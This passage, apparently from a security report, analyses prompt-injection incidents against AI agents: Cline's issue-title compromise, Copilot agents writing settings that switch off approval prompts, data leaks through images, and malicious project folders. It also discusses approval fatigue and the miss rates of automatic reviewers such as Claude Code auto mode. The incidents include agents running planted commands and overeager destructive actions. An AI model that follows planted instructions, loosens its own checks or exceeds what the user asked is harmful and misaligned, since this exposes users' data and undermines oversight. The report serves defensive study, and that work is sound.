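| EchoLeak | Default | Asked a question; no click | Image in the answer | Fixed May 2025 |
| Now Assist | Three defaults, plus unsupervised tools | Asked an agent to handle a ticket | Attacker's own ticket, or email where enabled | Documentation only |
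| Superhuman | Default, in a product built to read mail | Asked for a summary; no click | Image in the answer, or web search | Fixed by January 2026 |
| ZombieAgent | Opt-in app connection; memory on by default | Asked for a Gmail task, or shared a file | Web addresses opened by ChatGPT | Fixed December 2025 |
| Copilot Cowork | Default approval exception, plus an added skill | Uploaded the skill, asked for a recap, opened a message | Image in a Teams message | None reported |
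| Copilot for Word | Default | Drafted from an infected file | None needed | Still worked in July 2026 |

Most of the outlets are conveniences, such as loading an image, that people wouldn't normally think of as ways to send data. The weakness keeps returning because each vendor fixes its own product. Three months after Superhuman's last patch, PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* reported the same combination of an image and a Google Form in OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI has since fixed it. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes another Copilot leak, CVE-2026-24299, in which displayed content served as the outlet. Microsoft has also patched that flaw.

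Copilot Cowork is the clearest example of how design choices that each look safe can together leak a file. A message to oneself reaches nobody else, so an approval prompt seems pointless. Email and chat programs often display outside images, and a link that works without a login makes a file easy to share. Willison attributes the leak to the combination of all three, in which the unapproved message displays an image whose address reveals a link that opens the file. Removing any one of these choices would have stopped this version of the attack.

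Checking features individually cannot find such problems. A product with ten features of this kind has 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, and a team that has approved each feature separately has examined none of these combinations. The teams responsible for the features may also work on different products. In Cowork's case, the agent, the chat program and the file store each had its own rules for what was safe.

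In Now Assist, the combination gave attackers privileges rather than a way to send data out. Letting agents discover each other is harmless if they all have the same modest permissions and serve the same person, but it becomes dangerous when one reads text from strangers, another can change records, and both act for an administrator. ChatGPT's memory made the attack persistent by turning a single shared file into an instruction that ran before every answer.

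Vendors cannot reliably stop models from following planted text, so they close outlets or require approval instead. The Word attack shows the limit of this approach. It does its damage by altering the draft, which is what the product is designed to do, so Microsoft had no outlet to close. Microsoft tried blocking particular wording and then changing the model, but neither worked for long. Måløy argues that a model cannot reliably screen hostile text because it has to read the text to judge it, so "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection".

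### Repairs on the vendor's servers

In all six cases, the AI runs on the vendor's servers, so a fix applies to every customer's next request without anyone installing anything. This is how Microsoft could fix EchoLeak before most customers had heard of it. A flaw in software on people's own machines remains until they update it.

Central control also means that customers have to wait for the vendor to fix a flaw, because they cannot apply a repair themselves. Superhuman took three days to switch off its vulnerable features, OpenAI took 81 days to fix ZombieAgent, and Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak. When stolen data leaves from the vendor's servers, customers also have little means of checking whether they were attacked, so an assurance that none were harmed depends largely on the vendor's own records.

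Some repairs still depend on customers because they control the relevant setting. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes two other Copilot flaws that Måløy had reported earlier in 2026. The first was that a web page could plant a false memory through a "summarise" button, which Microsoft fixed for every organisation without their having to do anything. The second was that instructions in outside emails could manipulate Copilot in Outlook, and that fix works only if the organisation has turned on a feature that marks external senders. ServiceNow also hosts its platform, but it regards the agents' behaviour as intended, so each customer has to decide how to group and supervise them.

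A central fix can also be too narrow. OpenAI's rule against altering web addresses stopped the known attacks until Radware found one that worked without altering any addresses. In a general statement about prompt injection in Copilot, Microsoft notes that several behaviours researchers had reported could no longer be reproduced. If that counts as a fix, the Word attack was fixed in April, when Måløy's original wording stopped working, but he had a new version working the same day.

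## Flaws that needed an unusual or self-built setup

Other attacks worked because someone had made a setting less restrictive or built an agent unlike any that makers ship. How reassuring this is depends on whether the less restrictive setting is rare, the maker warned against it, and the attacker can switch it on.

### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent developed on GitHub, where users report bugs by opening "issues". On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an AI agent to sort these issues. It ran Claude Code through an Anthropic add-on for GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, called workflows, on temporary machines. Rizwan (2026), writing for Cline in *Post-mortem*, reports that any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run shell commands.

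The workflow copied each issue's title into the model's prompt, so a stranger could plant an instruction there. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan reports that Claude Opus 4.5 ran his code in every attempt on a copy of the repository.

The sorting workflow could read the code and edit issues, and its only valuable secret was an Anthropic API key. But GitHub lets all workflows on a project's main branch share a cache, which stores files so they don't have to be downloaded again. Cline's nightly release workflow loaded software from that cache. Code running in the sorting workflow could replace the cached files, and the release workflow would then run them with access to Cline's publishing credentials. Those credentials were as powerful as the ones for ordinary releases, because Cline published its nightly and ordinary versions under the same identities.

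Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private channel and by email. He tried to reach Cline three more times and received only a ticket number. When he published on 9 February, Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. Cline deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line tool, and left the exposed one active. The npm page staff checked afterward showed no active tokens. The next day Khan forwarded an anonymous claim that some credentials still worked, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

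Early on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish cline@2.3.0. The release matched the previous version except for an added instruction to install OpenClaw on the user's computer. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. Cline describes the added software as harmless and says that nobody accessed user data. Grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* comes from a vendor, so its count of affected machines is best treated as approximate. The release did not affect Cline's editor extension, which Khan notes had passed five million installs.

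The intruder probably stole the token some time before using it on 17 February, because Cline had already removed the workflow by that date. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) instead states that the intruder exploited the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it. Khan found failed nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February that showed signs of a cache-tampering tool he had published himself. He regards the sorting workflow as the most obvious way in but has not proved that the intruder used it. The stolen token and the unauthorised release are certain, but that prompt injection led to them is a strong inference.

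Cline's repairs address almost every step of the attack. It removed the AI workflows and decided that any replacement will be read-only and have no shell. Workflows that handle publishing credentials no longer use the cache. Cline also replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific workflow run, and staff must now test that old credentials have stopped working.

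### What Anthropic shipped and what Cline chose

By default, Anthropic's add-on ran only for people who could already change the repository. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) quotes its documentation, which labels the option to let anyone trigger it "RISKY" and reserves it for workflows with extremely limited permissions. Cline turned that option on and also allowed any shell command, file edits and web access, apparently ignoring the condition about permissions.

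Anthropic's own practice weakens that defence. Its published example of an issue-sorting workflow turned on the same option, with a comment that projects needed it if outsiders were to open issues. RyotaK found that many repositories had copied the weakness from this example, though he does not establish that Cline did. He also found that Anthropic used the option in its own repositories. Anthropic's own sorting workflow gave Claude far fewer tools than Cline's did, but it was still unsafe because the add-on published a summary of each run by default, and a planted instruction could put secrets into the summary.

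The default setting was also flawed, because its check for write access let through any GitHub App, a kind of automated account that anyone can create. An attacker could therefore start some workflows even though their operators had left the restriction in place. One such workflow ran in the add-on's own repository, so malicious code placed there could have spread to every project that used the add-on. Anthropic fixed the flaw in January 2026, four days after RyotaK reported it. Over the following months, it turned off the public summaries, made the agent ignore issues edited after the workflow started, and removed secrets from the environment of the programs Claude Code launches. RyotaK still advises against letting everyone start workflows, even with few permissions. He has reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system.

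Responsibility is therefore split. Cline chose the open trigger, the shell access and the shared publishing identity, and did not answer a report for over five weeks. Anthropic had demonstrated the open trigger but warned against it. GitHub designed the shared cache, and in November 2025 it changed how it clears full caches. By Khan's account, that change made this kind of tampering much quicker.

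Cline's users made none of these choices. A developer who installed version 2.3.0 was exposed even if every agent on their own machine was at its safest setting. In the earlier formula for total risk, a workflow like Cline's has a tiny share of use, s_c, but its harm, h_c, includes harm to everyone who installs what the project publishes. Suppose one project in 10,000 runs such a workflow and a compromise reaches 4,000 machines. All else equal, that workflow adds as much to the total as a setting that 40% of projects use and that endangers one machine each. Counting how many operators use a risky setting can therefore badly understate how many people it exposes. Cline's workflow did not have unusual access to credentials, either. Microsoft (2026) lists cloud credentials, package publishing tokens and keys for outside services among the things a GitHub workflow machine may hold.

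### Tests with the safeguards off

Researchers often loosen a setting themselves to see what an attack could do. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III* describes two such tests at the security company Trend Micro. In the first, after a user uploaded a Word document with hidden instructions, ChatGPT ran the attacker's code and extracted the document's contents. Park states that code execution is normally off and that someone had manually enabled it for this test, which the document could not have done.

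The second test went further and sent sensitive data to an attacker's server. But the target was Pandora, an agent that Trend Micro built for research, with unrestricted code execution and internet access. Pandora ran on GPT-4o, which also powered many products at the time. Park uses the test to show that a capable model does not protect an agent whose surrounding software has no safeguards. The test is good evidence for that point but provides little evidence of how often a real service would lose data.

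NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* describes attacks on coding agents that run commands without asking, a setting that people do use. The company's researchers created a fake software project as bait. Their first target was a demonstration agent from Anthropic that controls a computer through its screen. It came with a warning about prompt injection and advice to run it only in isolation. When asked to help with the project's open issues, the agent read one that the researchers had planted and ran the command in it, which gave them control of the machine.

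Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, did better at first. With its auto-run feature on, it read the same kind of issue, warned the user and refused. The researchers then moved the malicious code into a software package and proposed adding that package to the project. When the user asked Cursor to review open proposals, it installed the package to test the change, and the installation ran the code.

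NVIDIA presents this as indirect prompt injection, but it is close to Rehberger's archive attack, which Willison removed from that category. Installing a project's listed packages is a normal part of testing, so Cursor did not need to follow any planted instruction, and a filter for suspicious instructions might find nothing. An approval prompt would have given the user a chance to stop the installation, though many users would have allowed such a routine command. For agents that must run unattended, NVIDIA recommends a separate virtual machine with limited network access, which would contain the damage. It adds that companies can disable Cursor's auto-run or restrict it to listed commands.

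### Settings an attacker can change

In August 2025, Microsoft fixed CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot that made the user's choice of approval setting almost irrelevant. *GitHub Copilot*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, explains that Copilot's agent in the VS Code editor could write to files in the open project without asking. One of those files held the project's settings, which could include an experimental option that turned off every approval prompt. A planted instruction could get the agent to write that option into the file. The change took effect at once and let the agent run any command on the developer's machine.

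The user saw the edit on screen, with buttons to keep or undo it. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that this review came too late, because the editor had already saved the file and other parts of the program had acted on it. A GitHub researcher used the same weakness to change the settings that control how VS Code starts outside tools.

A little arithmetic shows why this matters for judging preconditions. Let *s* be the share of users who have already turned approvals off, and let *a* be the chance that a planted instruction gets the agent to turn them off for anyone else. The chance that approvals are off when the attacker needs them to be is then

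s + (1 − s) × a.

As an illustration, if 1% of users have turned approvals off and the attack can't change that setting, it can work on 1% of users. If it can also get the agent to turn approvals off for half of the remaining users, it can work on 50.5%. Requiring a particular setting therefore doesn't meaningfully limit an attack when the agent can change that setting itself. The attack then depends on whether the agent has permission to make the change, which Copilot had by default.

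Microsoft's official record, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10. It describes the attack as low in complexity and requiring only some action by the user. An assessment attached to the record in August 2025 noted no exploitation. The record lists Visual Studio 2022 as the affected product, but Rehberger demonstrated the attack in VS Code, a separate program.

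VS Code no longer lets the agent edit files outside the open project. GitHub (2025) announced that from version 1.104 the agent also asks before changing sensitive files. Rehberger warns that a project folder often holds the settings of several agents, so one agent could loosen another's rules. A fix has to cover every file that can grant permissions, including other products' files.

A flaw in Roo Code, another coding agent, did require a non-default setting. An attacker could make the agent write a task that the editor would run when the user reopened the project, but only if the user had already allowed the agent to write files without approval. The GitHub advisory rates the attack's complexity as high for that reason but still rates the severity as high. Roo Code's maintainers added the file type to a protected list, so even users with automatic approval have to confirm changes to it.

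### Trusting a folder

An attacker who supplies the whole project can include the settings with the code, so the attacker does not need an agent to change them. Utevsky's report *TrustFall*, published by the security company Adversa AI in May 2026, examined four terminal coding agents: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. Each asks whether the user trusts a newly opened folder, with "yes" already selected. If the user presses Enter, a malicious project can start its own MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools. These servers run with all the user's privileges and outside any sandbox.

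The code runs before the model has read anything, so this is not prompt injection in the strict sense. It matters here because a stranger can use a file to set what the agent may do. The setting is also common, because people normally accept the dialog when they start work on a project.

Gemini CLI's dialog lists the servers by name, and Cursor CLI's gives a general warning about them. The dialogs in Copilot CLI and Claude Code do not mention them. Claude Code's dialog used to warn that a project could run code this way and offered to open the folder with the servers disabled, but Anthropic removed the warning and the option in version 2.1.

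Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model. It holds that a user who trusts a folder has agreed to the project's whole configuration, so anything that happens afterwards is the boundary working as designed. Utevsky accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but objects that users cannot give informed consent to something the dialog does not mention. He adds that if a project's settings request bypass mode, Claude Code shows a red warning with "No, exit" selected, while a project that starts its own programs triggers no second warning. Anthropic answers that the two settings concern different surfaces and the red warning is an extra layer of defence.

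The consent argument fails when Claude Code runs unattended. Anthropic's GitHub add-on shows no trust dialog and enables a project's MCP servers automatically, so a stranger's proposed change could start a program without anyone's consent. Utevsky recommends not running the agent on changes proposed by outsiders. On a developer's own machine, an administrator-level settings file overrides the project's settings.

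Anthropic has treated some similar cases as vulnerabilities. Utevsky lists three that it patched between October 2025 and March 2026, all involving settings inside a project. In the last, CVE-2026-33068, a project could turn on bypass mode and skip the trust dialog. Anthropic decides what counts as a bug by whether the harm comes before or after the user accepts that dialog. The rule is clear, but it offers little protection to a user who doesn't know what accepting allows.

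VS Code's developers had the same argument in January 2026, after the security company Jamf described malicious projects that ran commands once the user trusted them. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that Daniel Imms of the VS Code team defended the trust dialog, saying that at some point it is "really on the user" not to dismiss it. Critics replied that people click through such warnings, and one long-time user did not know what the safer restricted mode did. Imms partly agreed. He suggested opening temporary and system folders in restricted mode without asking, and said the team planned to change the default for automatic tasks.

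### OpenClaw assistants open to the internet

Each OpenClaw user decides who can reach the assistant. In early 2026, many users put its control panel on the public internet. The assistant follows instructions from whoever is using the panel, so a stranger who gets in can instruct it directly instead of hiding instructions in an email.

Security companies disagree about whether this exposure was a default. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* states that OpenClaw accepts connections only from the machine it runs on by default, and that the documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote access. However, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that SecurityScorecard found OpenClaw accepts connections from any network by default.

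Cruz's account in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* fits Censys's version better. During installation, OpenClaw displays security warnings and has the user choose where it listens for connections. A user who chooses the wider network and connects from outside gets an error page, which recommends a private network but also names the option that removes the check. OpenClaw then requires a password or token, which can be a single letter. Most people who exposed a panel this way had therefore passed several obstacles, though OpenClaw's own instructions helped them past one. Cruz adds that online influencers recommended running OpenClaw on rented servers even while warning that it had no guardrails.

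The counts of exposed installations are large but hard to compare. Censys found 21,639 on 31 January. Cruz's employer, Bitsight, counted more than 30,000 over the 13 days to 8 February. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives SecurityScorecard's figure as 40,214, across 28,663 internet addresses. According to CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), 63,070 were live on 31 March, well below the February peak. The counting methods must differ, because that figure is higher than all the earlier counts even though it represents a fall.

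Most of the exposed panels that Censys found still required a token. Earlier versions, released as Clawdbot and Moltbot, could run without authentication, and Bitsight saw people still installing Moltbot after the name changed. Cruz quotes the operator of a decoy server who saw the first probes within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection, but the more sophisticated ones bypassed the model and attacked the server software. The counts of exposed panels therefore measure exposure to ordinary hacking at least as much as exposure to prompt injection. Closing the panel to outsiders would not stop a malicious email from reaching an assistant that reads its owner's mail.

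### Accepted risk and recommended risk

| Case | What the attack needed | How common | Did the maker warn? | Could the attacker bring it about? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | Open trigger, shell and shared cache | Many projects copied the open trigger | Yes, but its example used the trigger | No |
| Trend Micro's ChatGPT test | Code execution on | No figure | Off by default | No |
| NVIDIA's Cursor test | Auto-run on | No figure from NVIDIA | Companies can restrict it | No |
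| CVE-2025-53773 | Agent able to edit project settings | Default | Approvals-off option marked experimental | Yes, it could turn approvals off |
| TrustFall | User trusts the folder | Ordinary use | Only in general terms in two of four tools | Supplies the settings; the user must accept, except in automated runs |
| Exposed OpenClaw | Panel reachable from outside | Tens of thousands | Yes, during installation | No |

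Vendors can reasonably argue that users accepted the risk. A coding agent has to run code, and some people need it to run unattended. If vendors removed every dangerous option, users would probably find cruder ways to get the same result, as OpenClaw users did when they put a second program in front of it to make outside connections look local.

A user may have chosen a risky setting, but it would be odd to call that choice unusual or reckless when the product's maker recommends it. In June 2025, about two weeks before Rehberger reported the Copilot flaw, a user complained to GitHub's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, about having to click "Continue" all the time. Visual Studio Magazine's *Quick Tip for Faster Vibe Coding with Agentic AI in VS Code* (2025) reports that Dohmke recommended the same experimental option that the attack switched on. When a user starts autonomous work in Copilot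 CLI, a menu offers to enable all permissions. GitHub labels that choice "recommended" and says in its documentation that it gives the best results.

GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced in June that company administrators can stop Copilot CLI and VS Code from skipping approval prompts. This helps employees of companies that use the control, but someone working alone still has only the menu and its recommendation. The control would not have helped the people who installed cline@2.3.0, because they had never seen the warning about the open trigger and had no say in whether Cline used that trigger.

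## Who approves an agent's actions: users, standing permissions and automatic checks

The effectiveness of GitHub's control, like that of any rule against skipping approval prompts, depends on how carefully people read the prompts.

In Manual mode, Claude Code shows the developer most commands before running them and waits for a decision. The developer can allow the command once, refuse it, or allow it and tell Claude Code not to ask about such commands again. According to Anthropic, since version 2.1.247 the approval prompt may also include an option to approve the command and switch the session to auto mode.

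To answer sensibly, the developer has to work out what the command will do and whether the task calls for it, but the prompt often gives little help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial agents show the raw command on a single line. Some ask whether to allow the action without giving any context. Even a short command can hide its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a project's set-up script, so approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

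Checking the agent's work afterwards does not make up for a careless approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a secret, without leaving a trace in the finished code. The developer in the running example could review every line the agent wrote and still not learn that the password file had gone.

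### How often people say yes

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans for whole tasks. Anthropic infers that many users approve commands by reflex, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%.

On its own, a high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.9% of all commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex, which isn't subject to boredom, approves about 99% of the requests it sees. Claude Code users' responses to plans are more informative, because they show that users do refuse some requests. But a plan contains more to disagree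 with than a single command does, and gives the user more information. Some of the gap between approval rates for plans and commands may therefore come from how little the command prompts explain.

Surveys that don't rely on vendors' data have similar results. Wu and colleagues questioned 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. The survey cannot show why, but heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more approval prompts.

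These answers are self-reported, and "at least one type of action" is a low threshold. The team recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid research panel, did not seek a representative sample, and discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because respondents had finished too quickly. The 61% figure suggests that careful people make an exception for approvals, but it is a poor estimate of how many developers do so.

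Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners' decisions about whether to approve an action depended on its scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where the agent was running. Time pressure and trust affected how closely they checked. The same person may therefore check one command carefully and approve the next with little scrutiny.

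Some users supervise an agent by watching and interrupting it instead of approving each action. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. This kind of supervision can catch an agent that is slowly going wrong, but it is a weaker defence against data theft, which may take a single command.

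### Standing permissions and bypass mode

Salerno and colleagues warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired. A "don't ask again" button makes that mistake easy, because it appears when the user most wants the prompts to stop and turns one answer into a standing permission.

According to Anthropic's August data, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands as of June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter, such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so a rule that allows Python allows almost anything the user's account can do. If the developer had written such a rule so that the agent could run tests, the agent might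 not need further approval to steal the passwords.

Anthropic appears to give the 5% and the 43% as shares of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this broad. If they are instead shares of the people who wrote rules, about half did. Either way, many people who nominally use Manual mode have given up most of its protection.

About 62% of users had, at least once, either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Bypass mode was on from the start in 25% of interactive sessions, but a small group of heavy users could account for many of those sessions. Anthropic does not break that figure down by environment, and some of the sessions presumably ran in disposable containers.

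OpenAI has published no comparable percentages for Codex. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that a "sizable minority" of users in the company's internal traffic allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with all checks off. They write that too many approval prompts make users less safe by leading them to create such rules, choose the full-access setting, or approve actions without understanding them.

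Outside the two companies, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 the user had approved something without enough information to judge it. The reports show that automatic approval has harmed people without any attacker being involved, but they cannot show how common automatic approval is.

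*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared approving each action, automated review, and plain-language rules that participants wrote in advance about which consequences they would accept. The 113 participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of everyday tasks, and the agent sometimes went beyond what the user had asked. The study was aimed at people without a professional software background. Salerno and colleagues report that the written rules blocked less of this overreach than either alternative, and that a person explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when they came up. Professional developers might write better rules, but they would still have to answer prompts about actions their rules didn't settle.

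Narrow rules are still useful because they remove approval prompts that nobody needed to read, leaving users more attention for the rest. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a page of the Codex documentation, recommends allowing specific commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests, and warns that broad rules often remove the boundary the automatic reviewer is meant to enforce.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

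Nobody knows how many dangerous commands people saw, so the approval figures do not show how many they let through. To measure this directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured.

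Testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
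| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also shows how much a person would add as a second check behind auto mode, which Anthropic does not discuss. The two together would have stopped 943 commands, raising detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only six, or 5%, of those it missed. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but testers and auto mode seem to overlook the same commands. Multiplying their separate miss rates would therefore make the combination look safer than it is.

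People also did worse as prompts accumulated. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. Approval fatigue could explain the decline among people, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

With this many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. The larger doubts are about how well the study represents ordinary work. The testers were handling somebody else's code and faced no consequences for mistakes, and a developer guarding a live database might check more carefully. Each tester saw only one planted command. The vendor ran the study for Anthropic, which wanted to know whether to make auto mode the default. The planted commands were clearly dangerous,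 whereas a competent attacker would try to make an action look routine. That would probably lower both detection rates, but the study doesn't show which would fall further.

A reviewer also has to let harmless commands through, since one that refused everything would score 100% on detection. The reported results do not include how often auto mode would have blocked the harmless commands.

Even so, moderate errors would not close a gap this large. In the earlier calculation, a check that missed 11% kept the final risk to about 0.23%. A reviewer who missed 86.4%, as the testers did, would let it reach about 1.8%. Willison, who has long doubted that AI can be trusted to guard against prompt injection, accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve action after action, but he also pointed to the remaining 11%.

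### How auto mode decides

Auto mode has one check on what the agent reads and another on what it does. When the developer's agent fetches the attacker's page, a detector on Anthropic's servers scans the text for attempts to hijack the model. If it finds one, it leaves the planted text in place but adds a warning before the agent sees the page.

In the action check, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, then lets the agent read files and edit the project folder without further review. Most other actions, including shell commands and network requests, go to the checking model. Auto mode suspends standing permissions that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as the rule for Python, and restores them when the user leaves the mode. Otherwise, the most dangerous commands would bypass the checking model for many of the users who most need it. Anthropic admits that its list of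 such rules is bound to be incomplete.

According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a hijacked agent cannot argue for a bad action. If the agent tries to send the password file to an unfamiliar address, the checking model can recognize this as suspicious without knowing what the web page says, because the developer asked only for a summary of the page. However, the checking model cannot determine where the agent got a detail the user never mentioned.

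The check has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If the decision is to block, the model reviews the same material again with step-by-step reasoning, and the second result is final.

In auto mode, the checking model should never approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside party, even if the user asks. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. An organisation can add its own rules of this kind. The user can lift other blocks by naming the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" (overwrite a shared code history) is too vague because it does not name the branch.

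The user can also state limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to publish anything before a review. The checking model enforces these limits by rereading the conversation each time it checks an action. In a long session, Claude Code may shorten the conversation and lose the message that set the limit, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to ordinary approval prompts. When it runs without a person present, there is usually nobody to answer them. It used to stop the run at that point, but now it refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

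### How often the automatic check fails

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an early version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default checking model is now Sonnet 5, so these figures are a better guide to the design than to the current product.

| Test set | Error measured | Quick pass alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
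| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. Accepting the extra misses was practical for Anthropic because, at a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, users would often be blocked by mistake and might go back to bypass mode. Even at 0.4%, a session with 200 checked actions has about a 55% chance of at least one mistaken block, if the errors are independent.

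The 17% is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed change does not authorise overwriting its history. Anthropic tuned the checking model mainly to catch this kind of overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, because it had real examples of both.

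Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, tested later versions in a two-week pilot. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared a set of the successful ones. Anthropic then gave the checking model more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Part of that improvement comes from attacks that Anthropic had seen. The fairer test used a separate set that Apollo kept private. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version had also missed 12% of this set, the new version would miss 0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88%, or nearly 8%. The improvement therefore seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks. These miss rates don't estimate how many harmful actions get through in ordinary use,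 because Apollo built the attacks to find the checking model's weaknesses.

Anthropic examined sessions from ordinary use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, including only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

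These percentages cover only flagged sessions, which were already suspicious, so they do not show how often harm occurred across all sessions or which mode was safer overall. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the two modes would have the same overall rate of serious harm. Auto mode was also opt-in at the time, so the people who chose it may have worked differently or taken on different tasks. The comparison supports the experiment's result, but it is much weaker evidence, and it covers all kinds of harm, with no separate figure for prompt injection.

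OpenAI's Auto-review reviews only actions that would cross the boundary of Codex's sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and rejects seven. Codex finds a safer route in four of those seven cases, so the user is interrupted three times instead of 720. In artificial tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections aimed at running code, stealing secrets or uploading data. Across all the attack categories, including deletion and tampering, it caught 90.2%, though OpenAI judged most of the extra misses not serious enough to block.

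OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote their own tests, so a higher score for one product does not show that it is safer. Both report that attackers can get past their checks. OpenAI's testers found cases where the reviewer could be misled, and the company tells users not to treat it as a guarantee of security.

### From opt-in to default

Auto mode came out on 24 March 2026 as an opt-in research preview for Team plans, and Anthropic advised users to keep running it in isolated environments. It became generally available on 10 July. On 14 August it became the starting mode for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most other Claude apps would also start in auto mode the next week on the same plans.

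In August, auto mode was still opt-in for enterprise accounts and for customers who reach Claude through cloud providers such as Amazon. In current versions, interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan and provider, in VS Code as well as in the terminal. Administrators can turn auto mode off. Sessions at organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in Manual mode by default. People who had already set a different starting mode keep it unless they accept an offer to switch.

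Anthropic has also stopped a project's own settings files from starting a terminal session in auto mode or bypass mode, which closes a route that the malicious projects in the previous section could use.

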